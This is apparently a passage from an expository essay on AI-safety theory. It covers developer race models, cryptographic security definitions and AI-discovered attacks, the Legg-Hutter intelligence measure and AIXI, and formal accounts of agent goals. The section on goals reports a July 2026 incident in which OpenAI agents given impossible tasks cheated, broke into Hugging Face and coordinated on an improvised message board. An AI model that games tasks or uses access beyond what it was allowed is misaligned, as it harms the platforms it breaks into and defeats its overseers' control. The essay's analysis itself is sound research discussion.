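- **Capability *c*** is a team's skill, which chance sets anywhere from 0 to μ with equal likelihood. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
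- **Safety *s*** is each team's choice, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Enmity *e*** runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. By symmetry they all choose the same *s*. A team that raises its safety by a tiny amount δ gains δ/*n*, because it wins one race in *n*. It also lowers its chance of winning by δ/μ, and since winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, it loses *es*δ/μ. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*ne*), and teams choose full safety if that exceeds 1. When safety is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves it.

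If each team knows its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows everything, what matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up. At full enmity the leader can afford only as much safety as its margin, since with any more the runner-up would cut its own safety and overtake. For two teams at full enmity, the equilibria give these chances of disaster:

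| What teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

More information can thus raise the risk. Teams that know nothing about capabilities prepare for an average race, while two teams that find they are equally capable have no lead to give up for safety. The size of the effect depends on μ, and in the first column learning the rival's capability adds no risk.

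Enmity, *e*, is the weakest part of the model. At *e* = 1 a team is indifferent between a catastrophe and a rival's safe success, which is hard to believe of most developers. As *e* approaches 0, every team with no information chooses full safety. Nobody has measured *e*, so Rapoport's complaint applies here too. The uniform distribution of capability is also a free choice, like the choices that gave Bertrand three answers.

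The teams also move only once and cannot inspect each other's safety work. Nash's point about the RAND experiment suggests how much the single move matters, because developers who meet repeatedly can punish a rival that cuts corners. Knowing about rivals' safety work could then help, even if knowing about their capability hurts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies can change the payoffs, for instance by building trust or sharing the gains. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, worry that talk of a race may encourage developers to skimp on safety. The model seems more useful as a warning about one mechanism than as an estimate of risk.

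### From ciphers to definitions of security

For most of its history, cryptography had no definition of a secure cipher, and people trusted a cipher until somebody broke it. The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount taken from a repeating keyword, had a reputation as unbreakable for centuries before Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack in 1863. In 1949 Claude Shannon gave a strict definition called perfect secrecy, under which seeing the encrypted message does not change the probability of any possible message. He also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, which is impractical for most uses.

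Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, made the need for a usable definition more pressing. Anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only its owner can decrypt. In the basic version of RSA, the best-known scheme, the same message always produces the same ciphertext. If a voter sends either "yes" or "no", an eavesdropper can learn the vote without decrypting it, by encrypting both words with the public key and checking which result matches the voter's ciphertext.

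Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali ruled out such leaks in 1982 with a definition they called semantic security. It requires that seeing a ciphertext barely improves an efficient attacker's chance of working out anything about the message. An equivalent definition uses a game in which the attacker names two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one chosen by a fair coin, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker is right with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than one over any such power.

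No scheme that always encrypts a message the same way can meet this definition, so Goldwasser and Micali made encryption random. In a toy version, the owner multiplies two secret primes, 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77, along with the number 6, which is not a square modulo either prime. To send the bit 0, the sender chooses a random number *r* and sends the remainder of *r*² after division by 77. To send 1, the sender uses 6*r*² instead. With *r* = 2, 0 is encrypted as 4 and 1 as 24. With *r* = 5, they are encrypted as 25 and 73. The owner, who knows the primes, can easily tell the squares from the non-squares. When the product is hundreds of digits long, no efficient way to do this without the primes is publicly known.

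### What the proof guarantees

In this scheme an encrypted 0 is a random square and an encrypted 1 is a random non-square of a particular kind. An attacker who can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 can therefore tell these squares from these non-squares, and the hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm can do this. For messages of *k* bits, one message can be changed into another in at most *k* steps, one bit at a time. If an attacker distinguishes the encryptions of the two messages with advantage ε, at least one step must contribute at least ε/*k*, and that step gives an attack on a single bit. So any efficient attack on the scheme gives an efficient way to tell the squares from the non-squares.

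That guarantee is conditional on an assumption nobody has proved, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor the product and so break the scheme.

The definition can also omit something that matters. An interceptor can multiply the ciphertext 4 by the public number 6 to get 24, which turns an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1, without learning either value. Semantic security doesn't forbid this, and cryptographers later wrote stronger definitions that do. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that recover the key from the time a computer takes to decrypt, like the one Paul Kocher published in 1996. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes complained that the phrase "provable security" leads people to expect more than such proofs deliver. The bridge principles here are that real attackers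 have only the powers assumed in the definition and that real machines follow the scheme.

### The assumptions that failed in 2026

Several hardness assumptions were refuted in 2026. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard ones. The 3SUM hypothesis held that deciding whether three of *n* numbers add up to zero takes about *n*² steps, and the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis held that finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places takes about *n*³. Anthropic's model Claude discovered an algorithm that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

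Neither result bears on deployed cryptography. Both problems were already easy by its standards, since ciphers are designed so that an attack takes about 2^128 steps. For a billion numbers, the new exponent saves under 2% even if we ignore overheads. Theorists have designed public-key schemes around hypotheses of this type, but those schemes were never meant to protect the internet. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also refuted some related hypotheses. The reductions between problems are still valid after the refutation. Researchers proved them to show that one problem was at least as hard as another, and can now use them to turn a single fast algorithm into fast algorithms for many problems.

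Later in October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger-sounding assumption about how long it takes to find values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote at the cryptographer's prompting, uses the refutation to derive attacks on some lattice problems but finds no practical size at which they would beat known attacks.

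Much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, relies on hard problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one such problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Two standards from NIST, the US standards agency, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for signatures. In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on such structured lattices whose running time grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, far more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

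This affects deployed systems in principle, but not yet in practice. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The speed-up appears as *n* grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG expects the attack to improve and advises designers to make schemes easy to replace. One theoretical support for structured lattices had already weakened. A 2012 proof of "very strong hardness guarantees" for a related problem assumes that problems on ideal lattices, a highly structured kind, are hard. According to a June post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), no expert would now advocate relying on that assumption.

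The December warning does concern cryptography in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Otto (2026) connected the advice to the lattice attack in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that the lattice papers were unrelated. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that now protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. Officials see no immediate and widespread threat, but both companies have brought forward their own migration to the first half of 2027.

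They have not disclosed which systems are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early guesses. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of older public-key schemes, was affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were the most likely to be affected and that RSA might serve as a stopgap.

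RESI, which takes cryptography as its model, describes the field's inventions as having withstood decades of attack. That claim now needs qualifying, but the precedent still mostly holds. Designers state which problem each scheme depends on, so if one problem turns out to be easier than assumed, cryptographers know which schemes to replace and which to keep. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence should come from surviving scrutiny and adapting to new discoveries, not from an absence of attacks. Cryptographers can work this way because a hardness assumption, unlike the enmity between AI developers, is a short, public problem that anyone can try to solve.

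## Can superintelligence be defined mathematically?

The usual definition of superintelligence compares a machine with people, whose tools keep improving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report from June, notes that people could in theory match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. The report therefore limits the people in the comparison to the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with that technology, and must do it perhaps ten times as fast.

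Nobody could run that comparison. To give it some grounding, the DeepMind report relies on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence, which does not mention humans. Legg and Hutter also helped write the report.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses many informal definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then formalises each part of that definition.

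An environment is a rule that sets the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. That covers chess, the stock market and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe.

The agent's goal in each environment is to collect reward. The value *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π (pi) receives on average in environment μ (mu). Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in any environment to at most 1, so every value lies between 0 and 1 and they don't need a discount rate.

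There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a typical record of a trillion coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^−*K*. The intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its values:

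Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 next.

For example, we can compare a chess program with a simple learner that remembers which actions earned a reward, using three environments with made-up complexities. Two are ten-round games in which pressing the correct one of two buttons earns a reward of 0.1 each round. The third is a chess match in which a win earns 1. The chess program presses buttons at random, while the learner presses the wrong button in a round or two of each button game and always loses at chess.

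| Environment | *K* | Weight | Chess program | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The paying button alternates, starting with left | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 8 | 1/256 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.19** | **0.33** |

Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic learner because chess carries so little weight in their measure of intelligence.

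Legg and Hutter were less sure how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already score about as well as people do. A machine could then beat every human on Υ and still be worse than us at most of the tasks we care about. Genewein and colleagues don't name a score at which superintelligence begins, and they say they don't use the measure literally. So the mathematics provides a scale, but someone still has to decide informally where superintelligence starts on it.

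### Solomonoff prediction and AIXI

The scale has an upper end. To reach it, an agent has to work out which environment it is in, which is a prediction problem.

Solomonoff induction, the prediction scheme that MIRI used as its cautionary example, weights each program that reproduces the data so far by 2^−length, with length measured in bits. Suppose the data are 010101, and a 5-bit program prints 01 forever while a 12-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The first program gets 2^7 = 128 times the weight. If these are the only two programs, the scheme predicts that the next digit is 0 with a probability of about 99%. When a computable rule generates the sequence, the total number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the rule's complexity, however long the sequence runs.

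Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended this scheme from predicting to acting. His agent, AIXI, works as follows.

1. It starts with every computable environment, weighted by 2^−*K*.
2. After each observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' theorem.
3. For each available action, it calculates the average future reward across all environments, assuming that it will also choose well later.
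4. It takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose AIXI gives weight only to the two button games. Left is rewarded first in both, so it presses left. The game where left is always rewarded has twice the weight of the game where the rewarded button alternates, so it presses left again. If that press isn't rewarded, only the alternating game remains possible, and AIXI makes no more mistakes. It scores 1 in the game where left is always rewarded and 0.9 in the alternating game.

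AIXI has the highest weighted average across environments, but it need not be the best agent in any particular one. In the alternating game, an agent that switched to the right button in round two would earn 1 and beat AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one operated by AIXI, which would have to learn what a specialised system already knows about roads.

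No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, which follows almost directly from the definitions. A weighted mixture of environments behaves like a single random environment. An agent's Υ is its value in that mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value there.

Some other results about AIXI are weaker than they sound. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy has this property, even one that does nothing. For any policy and any rival that beats it in some environment, there is a point where the two act differently. We can define an environment that gives reward forever after the first policy's action at that point and never after the rival's, so the rival does worse there.

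AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but not necessarily the results of actions it never tries. For example, it can settle on a decent slot machine and never find out that the next one pays twice as much.

No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program for something, we would have to know which shorter programs eventually produce it and which run forever, and no algorithm can tell in every case. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter asked whether an algorithm could at least keep revising its answer until it settled on AIXI's action, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. They showed that no algorithm can do this for AIXI as Hutter defined it. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and increasingly accurate estimates of their value can never confirm a tie. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin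 of the best avoids this obstacle. Using a slightly different definition of value, Leike and Hutter found an algorithm that eventually settles on such an agent's action.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore needs a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Even a constant of 7 bits can change a weight by a factor of 128.

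Suppose the new machine has chess built in, so chess has a complexity of 1 and the button games have complexities of 5 and 6. The chess program now scores 0.52 and the learner 0.04, although neither agent has changed. Similarly, Bertrand's chord problem had three answers because the question did not specify a probability distribution.

The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction than for agents. A bad machine causes only a limited number of extra prediction errors, because new data correct its predictions. But an agent's beliefs also determine which data it sees, and Leike and Hutter used this to construct what they call a dogmatic prior.

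Any computable policy can serve as the dogma. For any such policy, there is a machine on which a very short program describes a world that looks normal while the agent obeys the dogma and gives it zero reward forever once it disobeys. If this world gets ten times the combined weight of all the ordinary environments, disobeying can earn at most 1/11, or about 0.09, on average. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. It never learns that the punishment isn't real, because the punishing world and the ordinary one predict the same observations until it disobeys.

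If the dogma is a rule that predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter proved that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum when Υ is defined using a different machine. They also proved that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum when Υ is defined using a suitable machine. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

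The natural reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a simple machine. Requiring a short translation to some reference machine means that someone must still choose the reference machine. Some critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

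### Universal AI without a world model

More exploration would free an agent from a dogmatic prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) analyses an agent called AIQI, which, unlike AIXI, has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts from its own past how much reward will follow each available action over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally picks one at random to explore.

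Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin of error, AIQI can be set up so that it eventually earns within that margin of the best possible reward. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.9, their proof allows at most one random choice per thousand steps on average. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, has such a guarantee for small margins across all computable environments.

The guarantee is less reassuring than it sounds because "best possible" means the best the agent can do from its current position. If a random action has led it into a trap with no exit, the best possible reward is low and AIQI meets the standard easily. Leike and Hutter made the same criticism of a weaker standard, and added that an agent may have to try things it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also holds only "eventually", whereas Υ counts reward from the first step.

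AIQI and AIXI differ when they learn from another agent's behaviour. Given that agent's record, AIXI can work out the best policy whenever any agent could. AIQI instead learns how well each action turned out for an agent that behaves like the one recorded, which may be a poor guide to what AIQI should do. So a theorem about AIXI does not automatically hold for every agent that is optimal in the long run.

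### Agents inside their environment

Kim and Lee's proof has one major condition, which they call a grain of truth. AIQI's hypotheses must include a correct account of its own future rewards, but those rewards depend on what AIQI predicts. Any agent that is part of the world it reasons about faces some version of this circularity.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can change herself and other things can change her. AIXI is like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, but it is not computable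 itself, so no world that contains AIXI is among its hypotheses.

An agent like Emmy can get even a trivial choice wrong. Suppose a program is designed to get as much money as possible and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing. If it finds one, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10.

Suppose there is such a proof. The program then takes $5, so it does not take $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so "if it takes $10, it gets nothing" is true. So if the proof exists, its conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and a program that searches long enough finds it and takes $5.

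This program is easy to repair, but the underlying difficulty is general. AIXI can compare its actions because it treats each one as an input from outside. An agent that knows itself well enough to predict its choice must work out what would happen if it took an action it predicts it won't take, and there is no agreed way to formalise that. Occasional random actions help only if similar choices recur.

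Researchers have made progress on the circularity. Kim and Lee meet their condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The oracle gives a random answer where a definite one would contradict itself. Genewein and colleagues also cite *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to agents whose environment contains other universal agents. These constructions remove a contradiction, but an agent with a reflective oracle is still far from a finite machine smaller than its world.

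### From the ideal to finite machines

Hutter proposed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It performs at least as well, in a sense he makes precise, as any agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most *t* steps per decision. Its own running time is of the order *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits (125 bytes), 2^*l* is about 10^301.

There is a finite program that comes much closer to AIXI than this suggests. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can score almost as well by looking up what AIXI would do in the first *k* steps and then doing anything at all. With a discount rate of 0.9, everything after step 44 makes up less than 1% of the total. If each step can bring only two different observations, the table needs about 18 trillion entries, which would fit in a data centre, but no general method can work out what those entries should be. Programs can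 come as close as we like to the maximum of Υ, though none reaches it exactly.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn Υ into a practical test by running agents in randomly sampled environments. Such a test can cover only a finite number of environments.

Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI, which they call universal AI, as an upper bound on superintelligence. The bound applies to an average score and to how much any system can learn from given data. It does not determine which feats a superintelligence could perform, because the speed of light and the duration of experiments also limit those. It also does not show how close today's methods can get to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues argue that a large model trained to predict varied data approximates Solomonoff's scheme, and that adding planning would bring it nearer to AIXI. They call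 such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", which seems right, because the theory describes what a predictor would approach with unlimited size and ideal training, which real systems lack.

### Judgement and new concepts

In the essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) objects that standard measures of intelligence omit some of the most important human capacities, including choosing worthwhile goals, judging when to give up, questioning the assumptions of a problem and inventing concepts.

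The mathematician Klainerman's best example comes from algebra. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Counting solved problems would give the two equal credit, although Galois's theory transformed algebra. Klainerman also asks what loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) could have led to the discovery of calculus.

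He names IQ tests rather than Υ. Legg and Hutter had answered a similar objection in 2007, arguing that creativity and imagination are relevant only if they make a measurable difference to performance in some well-defined environment, in which case Υ already includes them. In an environment that sets thousands of algebra problems in a row, an agent that develops Galois's theory early would get more reward than one that treats each equation separately. An environment that rewards predicting the motions of the planets would favour an agent that discovers calculus, even though calculus is not mentioned in the definition of the reward.

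This seems a strong defence of the definition, but it is not evidence that training on such rewards would produce calculus in a reasonable time. AIXI is little help with that question because it starts with every computable hypothesis and so never has to invent a concept, whereas a finite machine must find the useful hypotheses.

Klainerman also doubts that taste, intuition and similar qualities reduce to algorithms. The Legg-Hutter measure, Υ, could make that doubt precise. If someone proved a limit on Υ for feasible machines and people scored above it, human thought would have to contain something no computer can reproduce. Legg and Hutter knew of no such limit.

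His point about choosing goals is harder to answer. In the definition of Υ, each environment comes with its own reward, and the agent's only task is to collect it. An agent gets as much credit for pursuing a pointless goal as for a good one, and loses credit for refusing. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but an agent could have the highest possible Υ without being able to judge which goals are worth pursuing.

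## When does a system have goals, and does intelligence constrain them?

A common reason for not worrying about superintelligence is the belief that machines don't want anything. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that we imagine AI turning on humanity because we credit it with human emotions and drives, which machines lack. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to hold a similar view. In a recorded conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, later described his earlier arguments as basically "layer-1", meaning the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known answers.

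Gowers now puts the chance that AI has wants at "basically 100%". By a want he means "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", whether or not the system feels anything. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes these passages and compares this use of "want" with saying that a cat wants in because it is scratching at the door.

Gowers's main evidence is an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and an estimated 30–40% of its tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents' training had made them very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised board. It was easier to see that the agents had aims than to work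 out what they were, and Cheung notes that early reports got the motive wrong.

Boudry complains in *What Does AI Want?* that debates about superintelligence neglect what psychologists and biologists know about what having goals requires. Gowers's definition only partly answers this complaint, because people disagree about what is "reasonable to think". The formal work on goals is meant to distinguish agents from objects such as a stone that rolls downhill as if it were aiming for the valley.

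### From preferences to utilities

The oldest formal account of goals starts from preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

The proof also shows how to find that function. Suppose an agent likes a ticket to Rome best, then Paris, then Oslo. We can set the utility of Rome at 1 and Oslo at 0. By continuity, some gamble between Rome and Oslo is exactly as good as Paris. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of Rome, the utility of Paris is 0.7.

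We can use this number to predict other choices. Suppose the agent must choose between a coin flip for Rome or Paris and a gamble with an 80% chance of Rome and a 20% chance of Oslo. By independence, we can replace Paris in the coin flip with the gamble that is equally good. The flip then amounts to a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% chance of Rome, so the agent prefers it. The agent need not calculate anything. The utility function summarises its choices, and would do so equally well with a different zero and scale.

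### Money pumps

The usual argument that an AI would satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome, and will pay $10 for any swap it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Rome. A trader swaps that ticket for one to Oslo, then Oslo for Paris, then Paris for Rome, charging $10 each time. The agent has its original ticket back and is $30 poorer, and the trader can start again. Economists call this a money pump. There are similar schemes against agents that break the other axioms, though some need further assumptions about how the agent plans ahead.

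Yudkowsky and others used this to predict that training and competition, which penalise sure losses, will gradually remove the preferences that cause them. The resulting agent would satisfy the axioms and therefore, by the theorem, maximise expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of this argument, although he assumes that agents maximise expected utility in his own work on power-seeking. He calls this a substantive assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, but one that is compatible with any final goals.

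In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is nearly empty. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which it twitches at each step and 0 to all others. The same construction works for any behaviour, just as a thermostat maximises reward if it gets +1 for following a fixed rule. So knowing that an AI maximises some utility function over histories doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

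We can avoid this by restricting what the utility function ranks, for example to which ticket the agent holds and how much money it has. But a sensible agent may then violate the axioms. The traveller who paid $30 was exploited only if one ticket to Rome is as good as another. If it enjoys trading, the $30 bought something it wanted. The money pump argument therefore has to assume which differences between outcomes the agent cares about, which is much of what we wanted to find out.

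The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses, and Thornley argued that no other theorem cited in this debate shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid them. His main case is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between a ticket to Rome and a ticket to Paris, and still has none when the Rome ticket comes with a $10 fee. The tickets are not tied, because the fee would break a tie. A trader could get the agent to swap Rome for Paris, and then Paris for Rome plus the fee, leaving it with its original ticket and $10 less.

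The agent can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping Rome for Paris at no charge, it refuses to pay $10 to swap back, so it avoids the loss without ranking the two cities. Thornley has since proposed deliberately giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they do not resist shutdown.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that such an agent still has a reason to change. We can picture its preferences as a committee of two in which either member can veto a trade. One possible offer would give the first member 3 and take 1 from the second, and another would do the reverse. One member would veto each offer, so the committee refuses both. If the offers are equally likely, both members would gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on average by agreeing beforehand to accept whichever comes. A committee with that agreement acts as if it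 maximised the sum of its members' utilities. This seems a better argument than the money pump, but it concerns gains the agent misses and applies only if the agent can foresee the offers and commit in advance.

Another philosopher, Adam Bales, examined the exploitation argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concluded that it fails, although he thinks its failure helps show how to model advanced AI. Training also removes fewer weaknesses than the argument suggests, because it removes only those that hurt the system's performance during training. An AI that never meets the trader during training can therefore keep its cyclic preferences.

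Money pumps give a capable agent some reason to be consistent about things it cares about and often trades. But they don't show that the agent cares about anything beyond its own next action, and that kind of caring distinguishes a worrying system from the twitching robot.

### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. We can test this directly by changing those effects and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

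Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse runs left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Running right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and running left with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A real mouse that has had time to learn this will start running left, while a clockwork mouse will keep running right.

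The method can also separate ends from means. If the mouse gets cheese with the same probability wherever it stands, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so it valued its position only as a way of getting cheese. With enough such experiments, and under stated assumptions, Kenton and colleagues can recover which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test for agency to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training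 would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but a policy that no longer learns will not adapt by itself.

Language models are harder to classify by this distinction. A model's parameters may stay fixed while it works, but it can still stop using a command after reading that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the model itself has then adapted.

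### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares predictions of a system's behaviour made by assuming that it acts at random with predictions made by assuming that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible.

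For a single decision, the second prediction gives each action *a* a probability proportional to e^(β*u*(*a*)), where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected utility. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. MEG uses whichever β fits best:

MEG = average of [ln *P*(action) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of available actions, *P* is the probability under the best-fitting β, and the average runs over what the system actually does.

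We can apply this to a thermostat that controls a heat pump, which can warm or cool a room. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too hot the other half, and the utility function is 1 when the room is comfortable and −1 otherwise.

| What the thermostat does | MEG for comfort |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Chooses correctly 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always chooses correctly | 0.69 |
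| Always chooses wrongly, because someone swapped the wires | 0.69 |

In the second row, the best-fitting prediction gives the correct action a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random choice, and the difference is 0.19. The thermostat in the last row gets everything wrong but scores as high as one that gets everything right, because its actions are just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of the measure that would give it a negative score.

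A working thermostat gets the highest possible score on MEG but fails the test in Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents*. MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour in the situations it actually meets, while the other test depends on whether the system would adapt if those situations changed. Adaptation seems more relevant to arguments about superintelligence, because the concern is that a system will find another way to its goal when people block the first.

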